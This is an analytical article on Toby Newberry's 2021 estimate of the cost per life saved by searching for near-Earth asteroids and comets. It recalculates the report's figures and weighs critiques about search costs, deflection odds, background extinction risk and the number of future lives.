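# Newberry's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of detecting near-Earth objects

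## The report's question, formula and main result

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's. Astronomers have searched for the large ones since the 1990s, mainly to learn whether any of them will hit Earth. In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) estimates what that search has cost per life saved. The report gives one estimate for impacts that would kill billions of people and another for impacts that could wipe out humanity. The second also counts the loss of every life that would have followed.

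Toby Newberry worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied threats to human survival. Another Oxford group, the Global Priorities Institute, published his seven-page report in May 2021 as Technical Report T1-2021. The report is a working draft, and Newberry warns that it likely contains errors and promises a revision that examines the costs more closely. The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*, and the Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025.

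Part of Newberry's motive is to offer asteroid search as a counterexample to the view that nothing people do today could predictably affect the very distant future. Newberry concludes that steering the long-term future towards good ends is "well within our power". Only the extinction half of the estimate can support that conclusion, because the other half counts only the people who would die in the impact and in the years and decades after it.

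Asteroids are rocky, and most orbit between Mars and Jupiter. Comets are made of rock and ice, and their stretched orbits bring them near the Sun only briefly. This makes them hard to find, and nearly all search effort so far has gone into asteroids. The damage an object does depends on its mass, speed and composition, and on where it hits. Newberry sorts objects by diameter alone, as a proxy for mass, because the other properties explain less of the variation in damage or are harder to learn in advance.

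Diameter matters so much because an object's mass grows with the cube of its diameter. A table in *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that mostly studies the future of AI, lists an impact energy of 100,000 megatons for a 1 km object and a thousand times that for a 10 km object. Larger objects hit far less often, about once in 700,000 years at 1 km and once in 100 million years at 10 km.

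The programmes that search for near-Earth objects are loosely called Spaceguard. Their first target was to find 90% of the objects more than 1 km across by the end of 2008, according to NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003). By the time Newberry wrote, they had tracked over 95% of near-Earth asteroids of that size, very probably including all those at least 10 km across.

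The lives in Newberry's answers are expected lives. An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. The same NASA study put the risk that would remain after 2008 at about 300 casualties a year worldwide. Asteroids kill nobody in almost every year, so this figure is an average that spreads very rare, very large losses evenly over time. For tsunamis from smaller objects, the casualties are a proxy for property damage.

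### Matheny's estimate and Newberry's changes

Newberry started from a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, which estimated the cost-effectiveness of a hypothetical programme to detect asteroids and deflect any that threatened Earth. Matheny assumed that humanity, if it survives this century, will last as long as *Homo erectus* did, 1.6 million years, with a steady population of 10 billion. Extinction would then mean the loss of 1.6 × 10^16 years of life. Matheny put the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact this century at one in a million, and assumed that a $20 billion programme would halve it. The programme would then save an expected 8 billion life-years (0.5 × 1/1,000,000 × 1.6 × 10^16), at $2.50 each.

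*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) repeats the figure of $2.50 per life-year but gives the programme's cost as $1 billion. With Matheny's other inputs, that cost would come to about 12 cents per life-year, so the correct cost must be $20 billion.

Newberry made three changes to Matheny's estimate. The risk figures are newer and come mostly from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. The programme is the actual search of the past few decades rather than a proposed one. The central estimate also leaves out deflection: Newberry estimates the cost-effectiveness of finding an asteroid and treats what people could then do about it as a single number set outside the estimate.

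### The formula

Newberry treats a search as a way to buy information. The search either finds an object on course to hit Earth in the next century or finds none. Newberry ignores the tiny chance that it finds two. If it finds one, people can deflect the object, or build bunkers and evacuate the areas likely to suffer most. If it finds none, it has saved nobody, so Newberry values that outcome at about zero. This slightly undervalues the search, because knowing that no large asteroid is coming lets governments put off paying for defences, but that benefit is in money rather than lives.

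So only the first outcome counts. Its probability is P. Its value is the number of lives the impact would be expected to take, D, times the chance that advance detection averts the loss, A. As an illustration, Newberry imagines an impact that would kill 2 billion people and a 50% chance of averting those deaths, which makes the warning worth 1 billion lives. Multiplying by the probability that there is anything to warn about gives

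Benefit = P × D × A

Cost per life saved = Cost / (P × D × A)

P has to be the probability of an impact before the search, because the search changes it. Once astronomers had worked out the orbits of nearly all the big asteroids and found none on course to hit Earth, the chance of a 1–10 km impact in the next century fell from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 120,000. Using the later figure to evaluate the past search, with Newberry's other inputs unchanged, would give $600 million / (1/120,000 × 1.9 billion × 1/20), or about $758,000 per life, 24 times the published result. A perfect search would reduce P to zero, so it would appear to save no lives.

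This also means the formula estimates the search's expected cost-effectiveness as of when it began. Spaceguard has not so far saved anyone from a large asteroid, because it has found none that is going to hit Earth.

The estimate leaves out the cost of deflection, but this is a small omission, at least if people wait for a warning before they build anything, because they then pay only in the 1-in-5,000 case. A recalculation that takes the whole of Matheny's $20 billion as the cost of deflection gives an expected cost of $20 billion × 1/5,000 = $4 million, under 1% of what the search cost.

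### The past search, worked through

Newberry puts the cost of the search to date at about $600 million and uses a placeholder value of 1 in 20 for A throughout. The other inputs depend on the kind of impact. A *catastrophic impact* involves an object between 1 and 10 km across, and an *existential impact* involves one of 10 km or more. Newberry assumes that an existential impact has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction. The table's row of expected lives is recalculated from these inputs; the other rows are Newberry's.

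| | Catastrophic impact | Existential impact, Earthbound scenario | Existential impact, Solar System scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of impact (P) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Expected lives lost (D) | 1.9 billion | 10^12 | 10^25 |
| Chance of averting the loss (A) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Expected lives saved (P × D × A) | 19,000 | about 33,000 | about 3 × 10^17 |
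| Cost per life saved | about $31,600 | about $18,000 | $1 for about 500 million lives |

In the catastrophic case, P is 1/5,000, which matches NASA's estimate of one such impact in about half a million years. D is a quarter of the world's population, which Newberry puts at an average of 7.5 billion over the century. Since 1/5,000 × 1/20 is 1/100,000, the $600 million bought a one-in-100,000 chance of saving 1.9 billion people. In the formula, this is equivalent to saving 19,000 people for certain.

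For existential impacts, D is 1% of all future lives. Newberry puts the number of future lives at about 10^14 if humanity stays on Earth and about 10^27 if it fills the Solar System.

The possibility of extinction makes little difference to the estimate if humanity stays on Earth. An object of 10 km or more is 300 times less likely to hit than one of 1–10 km, while the expected loss is about 530 times larger. Dividing 530 by 300 gives roughly 1.75, which accounts for the whole difference between $31,600 and $18,000. The rarity of the impact and the 1% chance of extinction offset nearly all the effect of counting a hundred trillion future lives. Space settlement makes a much larger difference because it multiplies D by ten trillion and leaves every other input unchanged.

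Even $18,000 per life is high next to Matheny's result. At 80 years to a life, Matheny's $2.50 per life-year is $200 per life, 90 times cheaper. Their estimates of the size of the future are similar, since Matheny's 1.6 × 10^16 life-years is about 2 × 10^14 lives, twice Newberry's Earthbound number. They differ mainly in how much extinction risk the money removes. Matheny's programme removes half of a one-in-a-million risk, or 1 in 2 million. Newberry's removes 1/1.5 million × 1/100 × 1/20, or 1 in 3 billion. That is 1,500 times less, from a programme that cost about 33 times less. Most of the difference comes from Newberry's 1% and 5% factors, which Newberry presents as minimums.

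Newberry compares these costs with two benchmarks, using 2021 figures. Government programmes commonly value a statistical life, meaning what they will pay in safety measures to prevent one expected death, at around $9 million. The most effective traditional charities save a life for about $3,500. At $31,600 per life in the catastrophic case and $18,000 in the Earthbound existential case, the search is about 285 and 500 times cheaper, respectively, than the government benchmark, but about nine and five times more expensive than the charities.

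Newberry concludes that the search comfortably beat the government figure, and perhaps by "many orders of magnitude" if there is a reasonable chance that a large impact could cause extinction. Newberry also cites the charity figure but draws no conclusion about it. A factor of 500 is not quite three orders of magnitude, so the stronger wording depends on the Solar System scenario.

The finding that detection is less cost-effective than the charities is also uncertain, because it depends on A, which Newberry assumed for lack of good evidence. If A were 50%, as in Newberry's illustration, the catastrophic price would be a tenth of $31,600, or $3,160 per life, slightly better than the charities.

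Asteroid search also passes the government test in a newer model, but by a smaller margin. According to Darden School of Business' *Evaluating investments in asteroid detection*, Palley and colleagues found that the Vera Rubin telescope was worth its cost if a life is worth more than $1.18 million, and that adding the NEO Surveyor satellite made sense above $3 million. Both thresholds are far higher than $31,600, roughly as expected, because Spaceguard had already found most of the largest asteroids and left less risk for new instruments to remove.

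### "Lower bound" and "upper bound"

Newberry calls the catastrophic result a "robust lower bound" on cost-effectiveness and the existential result a "tentative upper bound". (Cost-effectiveness rises as the price falls, so a lower bound here is a maximum price.) Scientists agree that an object of 1 km or more would cause widespread destruction, so everyone should grant the search at least the value implied by the catastrophic result. They don't agree about extinction, since people live in a wide range of environments and have technology that might help some of them survive even a very large impact. The search could therefore be worth as much as the existential result implies, but only to someone who thinks the extinction risk is real.

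The first label is reasonable, but "robust" applies only to scientists' agreement that the impact would be devastating. There is no such agreement on the figure of 1.9 billion deaths, which Newberry describes as highly uncertain, let alone on a 5% chance of averting them.

The second label, "upper bound", is harder to defend. Newberry assumes *at least* a 1% chance of extinction and *at least* a 5% chance of averting the loss. Both numbers are in the denominator, so higher values reduce the cost per life. Under these assumptions, saving a life cost at most $18,000, which is a lower bound on cost-effectiveness. Higher values are plausible, since AI Impacts states that an object of more than 10 km would probably cause human extinction. If "probably" means 50%, a recalculation gives $18,000 × 1/50 = $360 per life, fifty times better than the supposed upper bound. If the chance of extinction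 is instead below about 0.57%, the existential cost per life exceeds $31,600 and the "upper" bound falls below the "lower" one. Newberry seems to mean only that the existential result is the more optimistic of two views, which is reasonable but doesn't make it a bound.

This is also a problem for the report's philosophical aim. Newberry's introduction claims that asteroid search has had a "robust and positive effect" on humanity's future, but the calculation needed to show this is the tentative one.

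The two results concern different objects, and the same $600 million paid to look for both. Anyone who thinks a 10 km asteroid might end humanity also expects a 2 km asteroid to kill a great many people, so on that view the benefits add up. For the Earthbound scenario, the total is 19,000 + 33,000 = 52,000 expected lives. Dividing $600 million by 52,000 gives about $11,500 per life, which is lower than either of Newberry's Earthbound figures but still more than three times what the best charities need per life.

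## The physical and cost inputs, and the estimate for further search

The $600 million behind these results is probably far too high for the benefit Newberry compares it with. Newberry mentions two costs, about $70 million for the programme as of 2013 and $600 million as a reasonable total to date. The larger figure draws on the NASA budgets in Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019). Dreier's yearly figures for 2008 to 2020, the last of which was a proposal, add up to $645 million. Of that, $234 million was for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a NASA spacecraft built to ram an asteroid and change its path, and only $411 million was for observing near-Earth objects.

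Newberry doesn't itemise the $600 million, but it almost certainly includes the cost of DART. Spending on observation alone was much lower, even after adding the decade before 2008, when NASA spent very little. Including DART would conflict with Newberry's method, which is meant to count only the cost of detection.

The timing of the spending matters more. In *Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing*, Charles Bolden told Congress in March 2013 that NASA had already catalogued an estimated 95% of objects over 1 km. About 90% of Dreier's $645 million dates from 2014 or later, when the search was mostly for smaller objects, which Newberry's benefit leaves out. Some of the money also served other purposes. The search budget doubled to $40 million in 2014, and Dreier links that increase to a NASA plan to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts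 to explore.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) puts the cost up to 2012 at $71 million, and *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad) uses $70 million. A rough check supports these estimates. Dreier's figures for 2008 to 2012 total $41 million. NASA's search budget was about $4 million in 2009, according to Holdren's *Prepared Statement By OSTP Director Holdren at a House Hearing* (2013). Ten earlier years at that rate would add $40 million, for a total of $81 million.

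The table shows what each cost implies. The last two rows are recalculations that keep Newberry's other inputs.

| Cost | What it covers | Catastrophic impact, per life | Existential impact (Earthbound), per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | Newberry's total to date | $31,600 | $18,000 |
| $411 million | Observation budgets, 2008–2020, without DART | $21,600 | $12,300 |
| $71 million | The search up to 2012 | $3,700 | $2,100 |

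The $71 million row best matches the benefit, but the catalogue was only 90–95% complete at that point, so the true costs per life are 5–10% higher than the row shows. The $71 million may also omit spending by other bodies. Holdren lists the Air Force, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation among the funders of telescopes that the search used. Leaving out the cost of those telescopes is right if they would have existed anyway.

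This one correction changes the comparison with charities. At $71 million, the search costs about as much per life saved as the best charities ($3,500) in the catastrophic case, and less in the existential case.

### Impact risk before and after the catalogue

The probability of an impact is the best-supported input. Newberry's 1 in 5,000 per century for objects of 1–10 km is an average based on the record of past impacts. A count of the objects now in orbit gives the same rate. A 2017 study for NASA by Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, estimated that about 934 near-Earth objects are larger than 1 km and that one hits Earth about every 500,000 years. Yeomans, then head of NASA's near-Earth object office, told Congress in 2013 that the interval was about 700,000 years. Using that rate would raise Newberry's $31,600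 to about $44,200, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

Searching rules out impacts by particular asteroids over the next hundred years, but it doesn't change how often asteroids hit Earth over the long run. The remaining risk comes from undiscovered asteroids. Newberry takes that risk from Ord's *The Precipice*, using the 1 in 120,000 already given for a 1–10 km asteroid and 1 in 150 million for one of 10 km or more.

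Both figures look like the long-run impact rate multiplied by the share of objects still missing. Thorstad gives the long-run rate as one impact in 6,000 centuries, and 5% of 1/6,000 is 1/120,000. For the largest asteroids, Greaves and MacAskill describe a search that had found all of them in 99% of the sky, and 1% of 1/1.5 million is 1/150 million. The estimate of the remaining risk is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of how many objects there are to find. Newberry writes that if the best population models are right, astronomers have already tracked every near-Earth asteroid over 1 km, and the remaining risk comes from uncertainty about the models.

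Multiplying 1 in 120,000 by 1.9 billion deaths gives about 16,000 expected deaths over the century, or 160 a year. Stokes and colleagues projected about 180 casualties a year as of 2023, 95% of them from the climatic effects of large impacts. Open Philanthropy's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013) reports the National Research Council's 2010 figure as 91 deaths a year. These estimates agree within a factor of two, which is good for a disaster that nobody has observed, and the agreement also lends some support to the 1.9 billion figure.

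### The chances of extinction and of averting it

The other two inputs, a 1% chance that a 10 km object would cause extinction and a 5% chance of averting the loss, are placeholders. Greaves and MacAskill took both numbers from Newberry, so their paper is not independent evidence for them.

It's hard to infer the risk of human extinction from the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Thorstad cites evidence that it killed every land vertebrate heavier than five kilograms, but points out that a technological civilisation can adapt to a sudden change of climate far better than dinosaurs could. For the sake of argument, Thorstad supposes a one-in-a-million chance that an impact by an object over 1 km would cause human extinction. Newberry's inputs imply a chance of about 1 in 30,000, since roughly one such impact in 300 involves a 10 km object and 1% of those would end humanity. The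 two guesses differ by a factor of about 30, and neither paper has evidence showing which is more accurate.

Newberry gives two reasons for saying so little about the chance of averting an impact. The first is that the evidence is poor, since nobody has ever averted one. The second is that discussing it could create an information hazard, the term Ord and others use for true information that could help someone do harm. A method for pushing an asteroid away from Earth might also help someone push one towards it. The natural risk is now so low that even a small chance of such misuse could outweigh the benefit of the technology. Ord's recommendations, as the EA Forum lists them, include research on deflecting objects over 1 km, perhaps limited to methods too imprecise to serve as weapons. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues against this concern. Aiming an asteroid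 at Earth would certainly be much harder than making one miss, because it takes a suitable object and great precision, and other countries would have time to push it away again.

The evidence on deflection improved the year after Newberry wrote. In September 2022 DART hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. The test showed that a spacecraft can steer itself into a small asteroid and measurably change its motion. Payload's *Congress Examines NASA’s Planetary Protection Duty* concludes that NASA could perhaps redirect an asteroid on course for Earth.

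But Dimorphos is only about 160 m across. A 1 km asteroid of the same density is about 240 times as massive, and a 10 km one about 240,000 times, so the same collision would change their speed by correspondingly less. Yeomans explains that a tiny change can still be enough, because its effect adds up over several years and the asteroid misses. Early detection therefore matters a great deal, because each extra decade of warning reduces the push a deflection mission must deliver. Even so, a 1 km object would need many spacecraft like DART, much heavier ones, or nuclear explosives, and nobody has tried any of these on an asteroid.

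DART is a reason to put the chance above 5% for objects near 1 km, which make up most of the 1–10 km class, if there are decades of warning. It provides very little evidence about 10 km objects, because much of the 5% for those has to come from shelters and stored food, which DART didn't test.

### Finding the remaining asteroids

Newberry also estimates that it would cost $1.2 billion to improve the population models and track any large asteroids that astronomers have missed. Newberry estimates the cost per life at around $75,000 for catastrophic impacts and just under $1,800 for existential ones in the Earthbound scenario.

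The second figure can't be right. It implies that finishing the search would be ten times more cost-effective than the past search, which cost $18,000 per life on the same assumptions. But the remaining search costs twice as much and addresses a risk 100 times smaller, so it should be 200 times less cost-effective.

This is because neither of Newberry's calculations includes the 1-in-20 chance of averting the loss, and the existential one also omits the 1% chance that the impact causes extinction. The last two rows of the table are recalculations that include these factors.

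| | Catastrophic impact | Existential impact (Earthbound) |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining probability of impact | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 150 million |
| Lives at stake | 1.9 billion | 10^14 |
| Expected lives lost, as published | about 16,000 | about 670,000 |
| Cost per life, as published | about $75,000 | just under $1,800 |
| Omitted factors | 1/20 | 1/20 and 1/100 |
| Expected lives saved, corrected | about 790 | about 330 |
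| Cost per life, corrected | about $1.5 million | about $3.6 million |

The existential figure rises 2,000-fold. The missing 1% probably comes from a wording error. Newberry describes 1 in 150 million as the chance of an impact "leading to human extinction", whereas Greaves and MacAskill use the same number from Ord as the chance of a *collision* with a 10 km asteroid. Only their reading fits the long-run rate. They also keep both factors, and their result for further search agrees with $3.6 million after rounding.

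Newberry applies the 1-in-20 factor, for deflecting an asteroid or surviving its impact, to the past search but not to further search. The omission may have been deliberate, since the report says that more work could reduce the 16,000 expected deaths "to near zero". The estimated risk would indeed fall almost to nothing if astronomers completed the catalogue and found nothing on course for Earth, but that would not save any lives. Further search can save lives only if it finds an asteroid on course for Earth, and people would then still have to deflect it or survive the impact. The factor therefore applies to further search for the same reason it applies to the past search.

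Thorstad's estimate for the past search omits a factor in a similar way. Thorstad uses a cost of $70 million, 10^13 future lives, one impact in 6,000 centuries and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if an impact happens, and arrives at about $7 per future life. Multiplying the last three inputs gives 10^13 × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000, or about 1,700 expected lives, at a cost of $42,000 each. The result is $7 only if the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact is left out.

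Newberry's corrected costs per life are still below the $9 million government benchmark, by a factor of six in the catastrophic case and 2.5 in the existential one. They are higher than those of the best charities by factors of about 430 and 1,000. A better defence wouldn't close that gap, because the costs would still be $75,000 and $180,000 per life even if people could avert every impact they detected.

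The $1.2 billion is extrapolated from Dreier's budgets, so it may include money for DART. It is still plausible, since it falls within the $750 million to $2 billion that Stokes and colleagues estimated for several search systems. Those systems would find 90% of objects over 140 m within 9 to 25 years, along with most of the large ones still undiscovered. Across that price range, further search passes the government test, with a corrected cost per life of about $0.9 million to $2.5 million for catastrophic impacts and about $2.3 million to $6 million for existential ones.

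### Comets

Newberry also proposes extending the search to comets. Following Ord, Newberry puts the chance of a catastrophic comet impact at about 1 in 120,000 over the next century, the same as for the asteroids not yet found. If a comet search also cost $1.2 billion, the corrected result would again be $1.5 million per life. Newberry expects the search to cost considerably more, because comets are much harder to find.

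The risk may also be smaller than that. Stokes and colleagues found that long-period comets, which take centuries or more to orbit the Sun, come close to Earth about a hundredth as often as asteroids and make up about 1% of the total risk. If that means 1% of the original 1 in 5,000, the chance is 1 in 500,000 and the cost rises to about $6.3 million per life, before accounting for the difficulty of the search.

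Newberry's estimate also doesn't account for warning time. Stokes and colleagues found that a good asteroid survey would give at least months of notice of most threatening long-period comets. That is enough time to store food and move people, but probably not to build and launch a deflection mission and wait for a small push to move the comet off its collision course. The chance of averting the loss should therefore be lower for comets than for asteroids. Stokes and colleagues advised NASA to spend its limited money on asteroids and short-period comets, which return often enough to catalogue, and these numbers clearly support that advice.

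### The search in 2026

Astronomers have catalogued nearly all the large asteroids, so the search has moved to objects of 140 m or more, which can devastate a region. Stokes and colleagues estimated that there are about 25,000. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of them by 2020. The share found was about 25% in April 2013, according to Yeomans, and 40% in January 2019, according to Dreier. NASA missed the deadline, and a House subcommittee was still examining its progress in May 2025 (House Science Committee, *From Detection to Deflection*, 2025).

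Two telescopes should speed this up. Yeomans cited simulations in which the first, the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, catalogues about 25% of the 140 m objects in its first five years and 45% in ten. The second, NEO Surveyor, is an infrared space telescope that can find dark asteroids because it detects their heat. Dreier reported in 2019 that NASA officials expected it to reach the 90% goal 15 years sooner than ground-based telescopes could. Its predecessor, NEOWISE, went offline in 2024, according to Julia Busiek of the University of California's newsroom. *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* gives 2027 as NEO Surveyor's planned launch year. The spacecraft was still under construction in October 2026, and NASA (2026) reported progress on its largest component, the sunshade.

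These projects weaken the case for anyone else to fund the further search that Newberry considers. A survey that can find 140 m objects will also find most of the remaining undiscovered 1 km asteroids at no extra cost, so a donor's additional money would buy much less than the average figures above suggest.

Lobbying for *deflection* might be a better use of a donor's money. A 2022 estimate, based on a week's desk research, is that lobbying the US government for a standby deflection rocket would save 1,352 healthy life-years per $100,000, making it about twice as cost-effective as a top charity. The estimate counts each death averted as 29.3 healthy life-years, so this is around $2,200 per life. It includes deaths and injuries from impacts by all objects larger than 50 m, but excludes future generations.

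That figure isn't comparable with Newberry's. Most of the cost in that estimate is lobbyists' fees. It counts the rocket at only $593,000, because it assumes that government money would otherwise do far less good than a donor's. It also assumes a deflection mission has a 98% chance of success, while Newberry assumes 5%. Finally, it assumes that astronomers have found only about 40% of the dangerous objects, which is the share for those over 140 m. Most of the estimated benefit comes from objects over 1.5 km, and astronomers had found about 95% of those, so the remaining risk from them is roughly a twelfth of what the estimate assumes.

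## The number of future lives at stake

For existential impacts, the expected loss D is 1% of all future lives, so Newberry's result depends directly on how many there will be. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021), a companion report from the same month, estimates this number for several possible futures by multiplying the length of humanity's future by the number of lives per century.

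In the Earthbound scenario, the population stays at about 11 billion, the United Nations projection for 2100, for another million years. Newberry counts this as 11 billion lives per century, which assumes people live about 100 years. Over 10,000 centuries, that makes 1.1 × 10^14 lives, about a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived. A million years is a fairly ordinary lifespan for a species, since mammal species last 1 to 10 million years and species closely related to humans lasted about 970,000 years.

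Newberry assumes that energy limits how many people the Solar System can support. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as Earth receives, so it could support roughly two billion times as many people as Earth, or 2 × 10^19 lives per century. The Sun has about five billion years left. Newberry treats every duration between one million and five billion years as equally likely, which gives an average of 2.5 billion years, or 25 million centuries. Multiplying lives per century by the number of centuries gives 5 × 10^26, which Newberry rounds to 10^27. The assumption about duration is very optimistic, because it leaves only a 0.2% chance that humanity lasts less than 10 million years.

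The estimate rises to about 10^35 future lives if humanity settles the Milky Way, and to 10^46 if it settles every galaxy it can reach. Digital persons, meaning people who exist as computer programs, could raise the total to 10^54. Newberry combines the scenarios in a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs and averages the results. Readers can enter their own probability for each scenario.

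Newberry's overall estimate is around 10^30 future lives. Newberry doesn't state the probabilities behind it, but an average like this comes almost entirely from the largest scenarios. A 1-in-100,000 chance of settling the Milky Way would be enough to produce it.

Newberry also gives an example for an "extremely conservative reader", who sees a 1-in-10,000 chance of filling the Solar System and no chance of going further. The stated result of 10^28 lives can't be right, because it is more than the Solar System scenario would hold if it were certain. Recalculating gives 10^27 × 1/10,000 = 10^23 lives. The tiny share of resources this reader expects to go to digital persons adds only 0.1% to this total.

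The estimate of a million years on Earth accounts only for natural disasters. Newberry accepts that people might destroy themselves, and cites estimates of a 1% to 20% risk of extinction in the next 100 years. But these dangers can at most reduce the expected million years to zero, while learning to control them could add hundreds of millions of years. For example, a 50% chance of early extinction takes 500,000 years off humanity's expected lifespan, while a 1-in-1,000 chance of lasting a billion years adds a million. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument only works if a very long and safe future has a real chance of happening.

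### Background risk

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that totals like these ignore background risk, the chance that something else ends humanity. Stopping an asteroid this century saves 10^14 lives only if nothing else kills everyone during the next million years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he works out what happens if the risk of extinction is the same in every century.

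Call that risk r, and let N be the number of lives in a century. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected number of future lives is therefore

N(1 − r) + N(1 − r)^2 + N(1 − r)^3 + … = N(1 − r)/r

With N = 10^10 and r = 20%, this is 10^10 × 0.8/0.2 = 4 × 10^10 lives, about five times the number of people alive today. How long Earth stays habitable hardly affects this figure, because humanity would almost certainly die out long before Earth became uninhabitable.

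The table applies Thorstad's totals to Newberry's result for the past search. Both cost columns are recalculations. For example, 4 × 10^10 is 2,500 times smaller than 10^14, so the $18,000 becomes $45 million.

| Risk per century | Expected future lives | Cost per life, future lives only | Cost per life, with immediate deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 × 10^10 | $45 million | $7.8 million |
| 1% | 10^12 | $1.8 million | $1.5 million |
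| 0.1% | 10^13 | $180,000 | $177,000 |

The last column includes the people an existential impact would kill immediately. Newberry could safely leave them out because future lives vastly outnumber them in the original estimate, but this is no longer true at a 20% risk. One per cent of 4 × 10^10 future lives is 400 million, while the impact would surely kill at least the 1.9 billion people that Newberry assumes for smaller objects. Including both groups gives a cost of $600 million / (1/1.5 million × 2.3 billion × 1/20), or about $7.8 million per life. With the better-matched cost of $71 million, every figure in the table would be about eight times lower.

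A risk of 20% per century is close to Ord's estimate of the total risk of existential catastrophe this century, which is about one in six. The formula gives Newberry's 10^14 if the risk is only 1 in 10,000 per century. The disagreement about the Earthbound figure is therefore about the long-run level of risk. Thorstad points out the odd consequence that the more dangerous someone thinks the world will always be, the less they should pay to remove any single danger.

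In the Solar System scenario, Thorstad's formula still gives 4 × 10^19 lives at a risk of 20% per century, but only because Thorstad generously assumes that the Solar System is full from the start. If filling it takes 100,000 years instead, the chance of surviving that long at a 20% risk is about 1 in 10^97, so the scenario adds almost nothing. At a 1% risk, the chance is about 1 in 23,000, which leaves some 4 × 10^16 expected lives, still 400 times the Earthbound number. A constant risk of 1% therefore isn't enough to dismiss space settlement, at least for someone who is confident that people will attempt it.

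### Whether the risk will fall

Thorstad's formula assumes that the risk never changes. Ord and others expect humanity to pass through a dangerous period and then become much safer, an idea known as the time of perils hypothesis. If this hypothesis has even a modest chance of being true, the expected number of future lives is again very large. For example, if humanity has a 1% chance of becoming almost perfectly safe and living on Earth for a billion years, and that future holds 10^17 lives, it adds 10^15 to the expected number, ten times Newberry's figure. The past search would then cost $1,800 per life, even if the other 99% of possibilities added no future lives.

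The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that very advanced AI, for example, might remove almost all risk of extinction for billions of years. Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 10% chance that such safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity, having escaped one disaster, avoids all the others until it reaches that safety. Together these make preventing extinction 100 times less valuable, which is a small loss if the future could hold 10^52 people. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues similarly that a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to make the expected stakes enormous.

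Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, replies that the 1% needs an argument. The hypothesis combines the strong claims that risk is very high now, will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and will then stay low without exception for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad doubts that the probability of all this is anywhere near 1%, and doesn't think even 10^-15 is obviously too low. People can invent any number of futures with huge stakes, including one in which a dictator tortures everyone for ages, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true.

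Chappell replied in the comments that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works. Thorstad's published work had called the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive", and an inconclusive argument can still leave the hypothesis with a probability large enough to matter. In another forum comment, Thorstad explained that he used the word to let readers judge for themselves how weak the arguments are.

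Chappell is right about the logic, and Thorstad is right that the probability needs evidence. How much evidence it needs depends on the size of the assumed future. An estimate that starts from 10^52 lives can be reduced by many factors of ten and still be large, but Newberry's Earthbound scenario can be reduced by only a few. If the chance of a billion safe years on Earth is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100, that future contributes 10^12 lives, and the cost per life returns to $1.8 million. Thorstad adds that supporters of longtermism answer several objections at once by accepting a lower estimate, and each answer lowers it by more factors of ten.

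### Falling fertility

Even if humanity lasts, its population may shrink. The average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from over 5 in 1965 to about 2.3, and many countries are far below the 2 or so needed to keep a population steady. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the world average settles at 1.66. Each generation would then be about a fifth smaller than the last, so total future births would approach a limit, which Geruso and Spears put at 20 to 30 billion. Using that figure in place of Newberry's 10^14 gives a cost of $60 million to $90 million per future life.

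Thorstad disputes the view that groups with large families will reverse the decline, arguing that fertility is falling in those groups too and that children often don't share their parents' views on family size. But nobody can know what family size will be in a thousand years, so assuming a fertility rate of 1.66 forever is as bold as Newberry's assumption of a steady population of 11 billion. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* again relies on small probabilities. If there is a 1% chance that people fill the available space, the expected number of future lives is only 100 times smaller than if they were certain to fill it.

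### Catastrophes that humanity survives

The economists Alexandrie and Eden (2023) raise a different problem in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, later a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). They grant that the future probably holds vast numbers of good lives and that these count as much as present ones, but they question whether extinction is the only disaster that would prevent a large share of those future lives.

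They begin with policymakers who care only about people alive today. Such policymakers spend on each danger until an extra dollar does equally well everywhere at saving current lives. For a donor who also cares about the future, the value of one more dollar is then proportional to

Long-term value ratio = share of all present and future lives lost / share of current lives lost

Extinction kills everyone alive and prevents all future lives, so its ratio is 1. A catastrophe that kills a quarter of humanity also has a ratio of 1 if the population stays a quarter smaller forever. If the population soon recovers, the ratio is close to zero.

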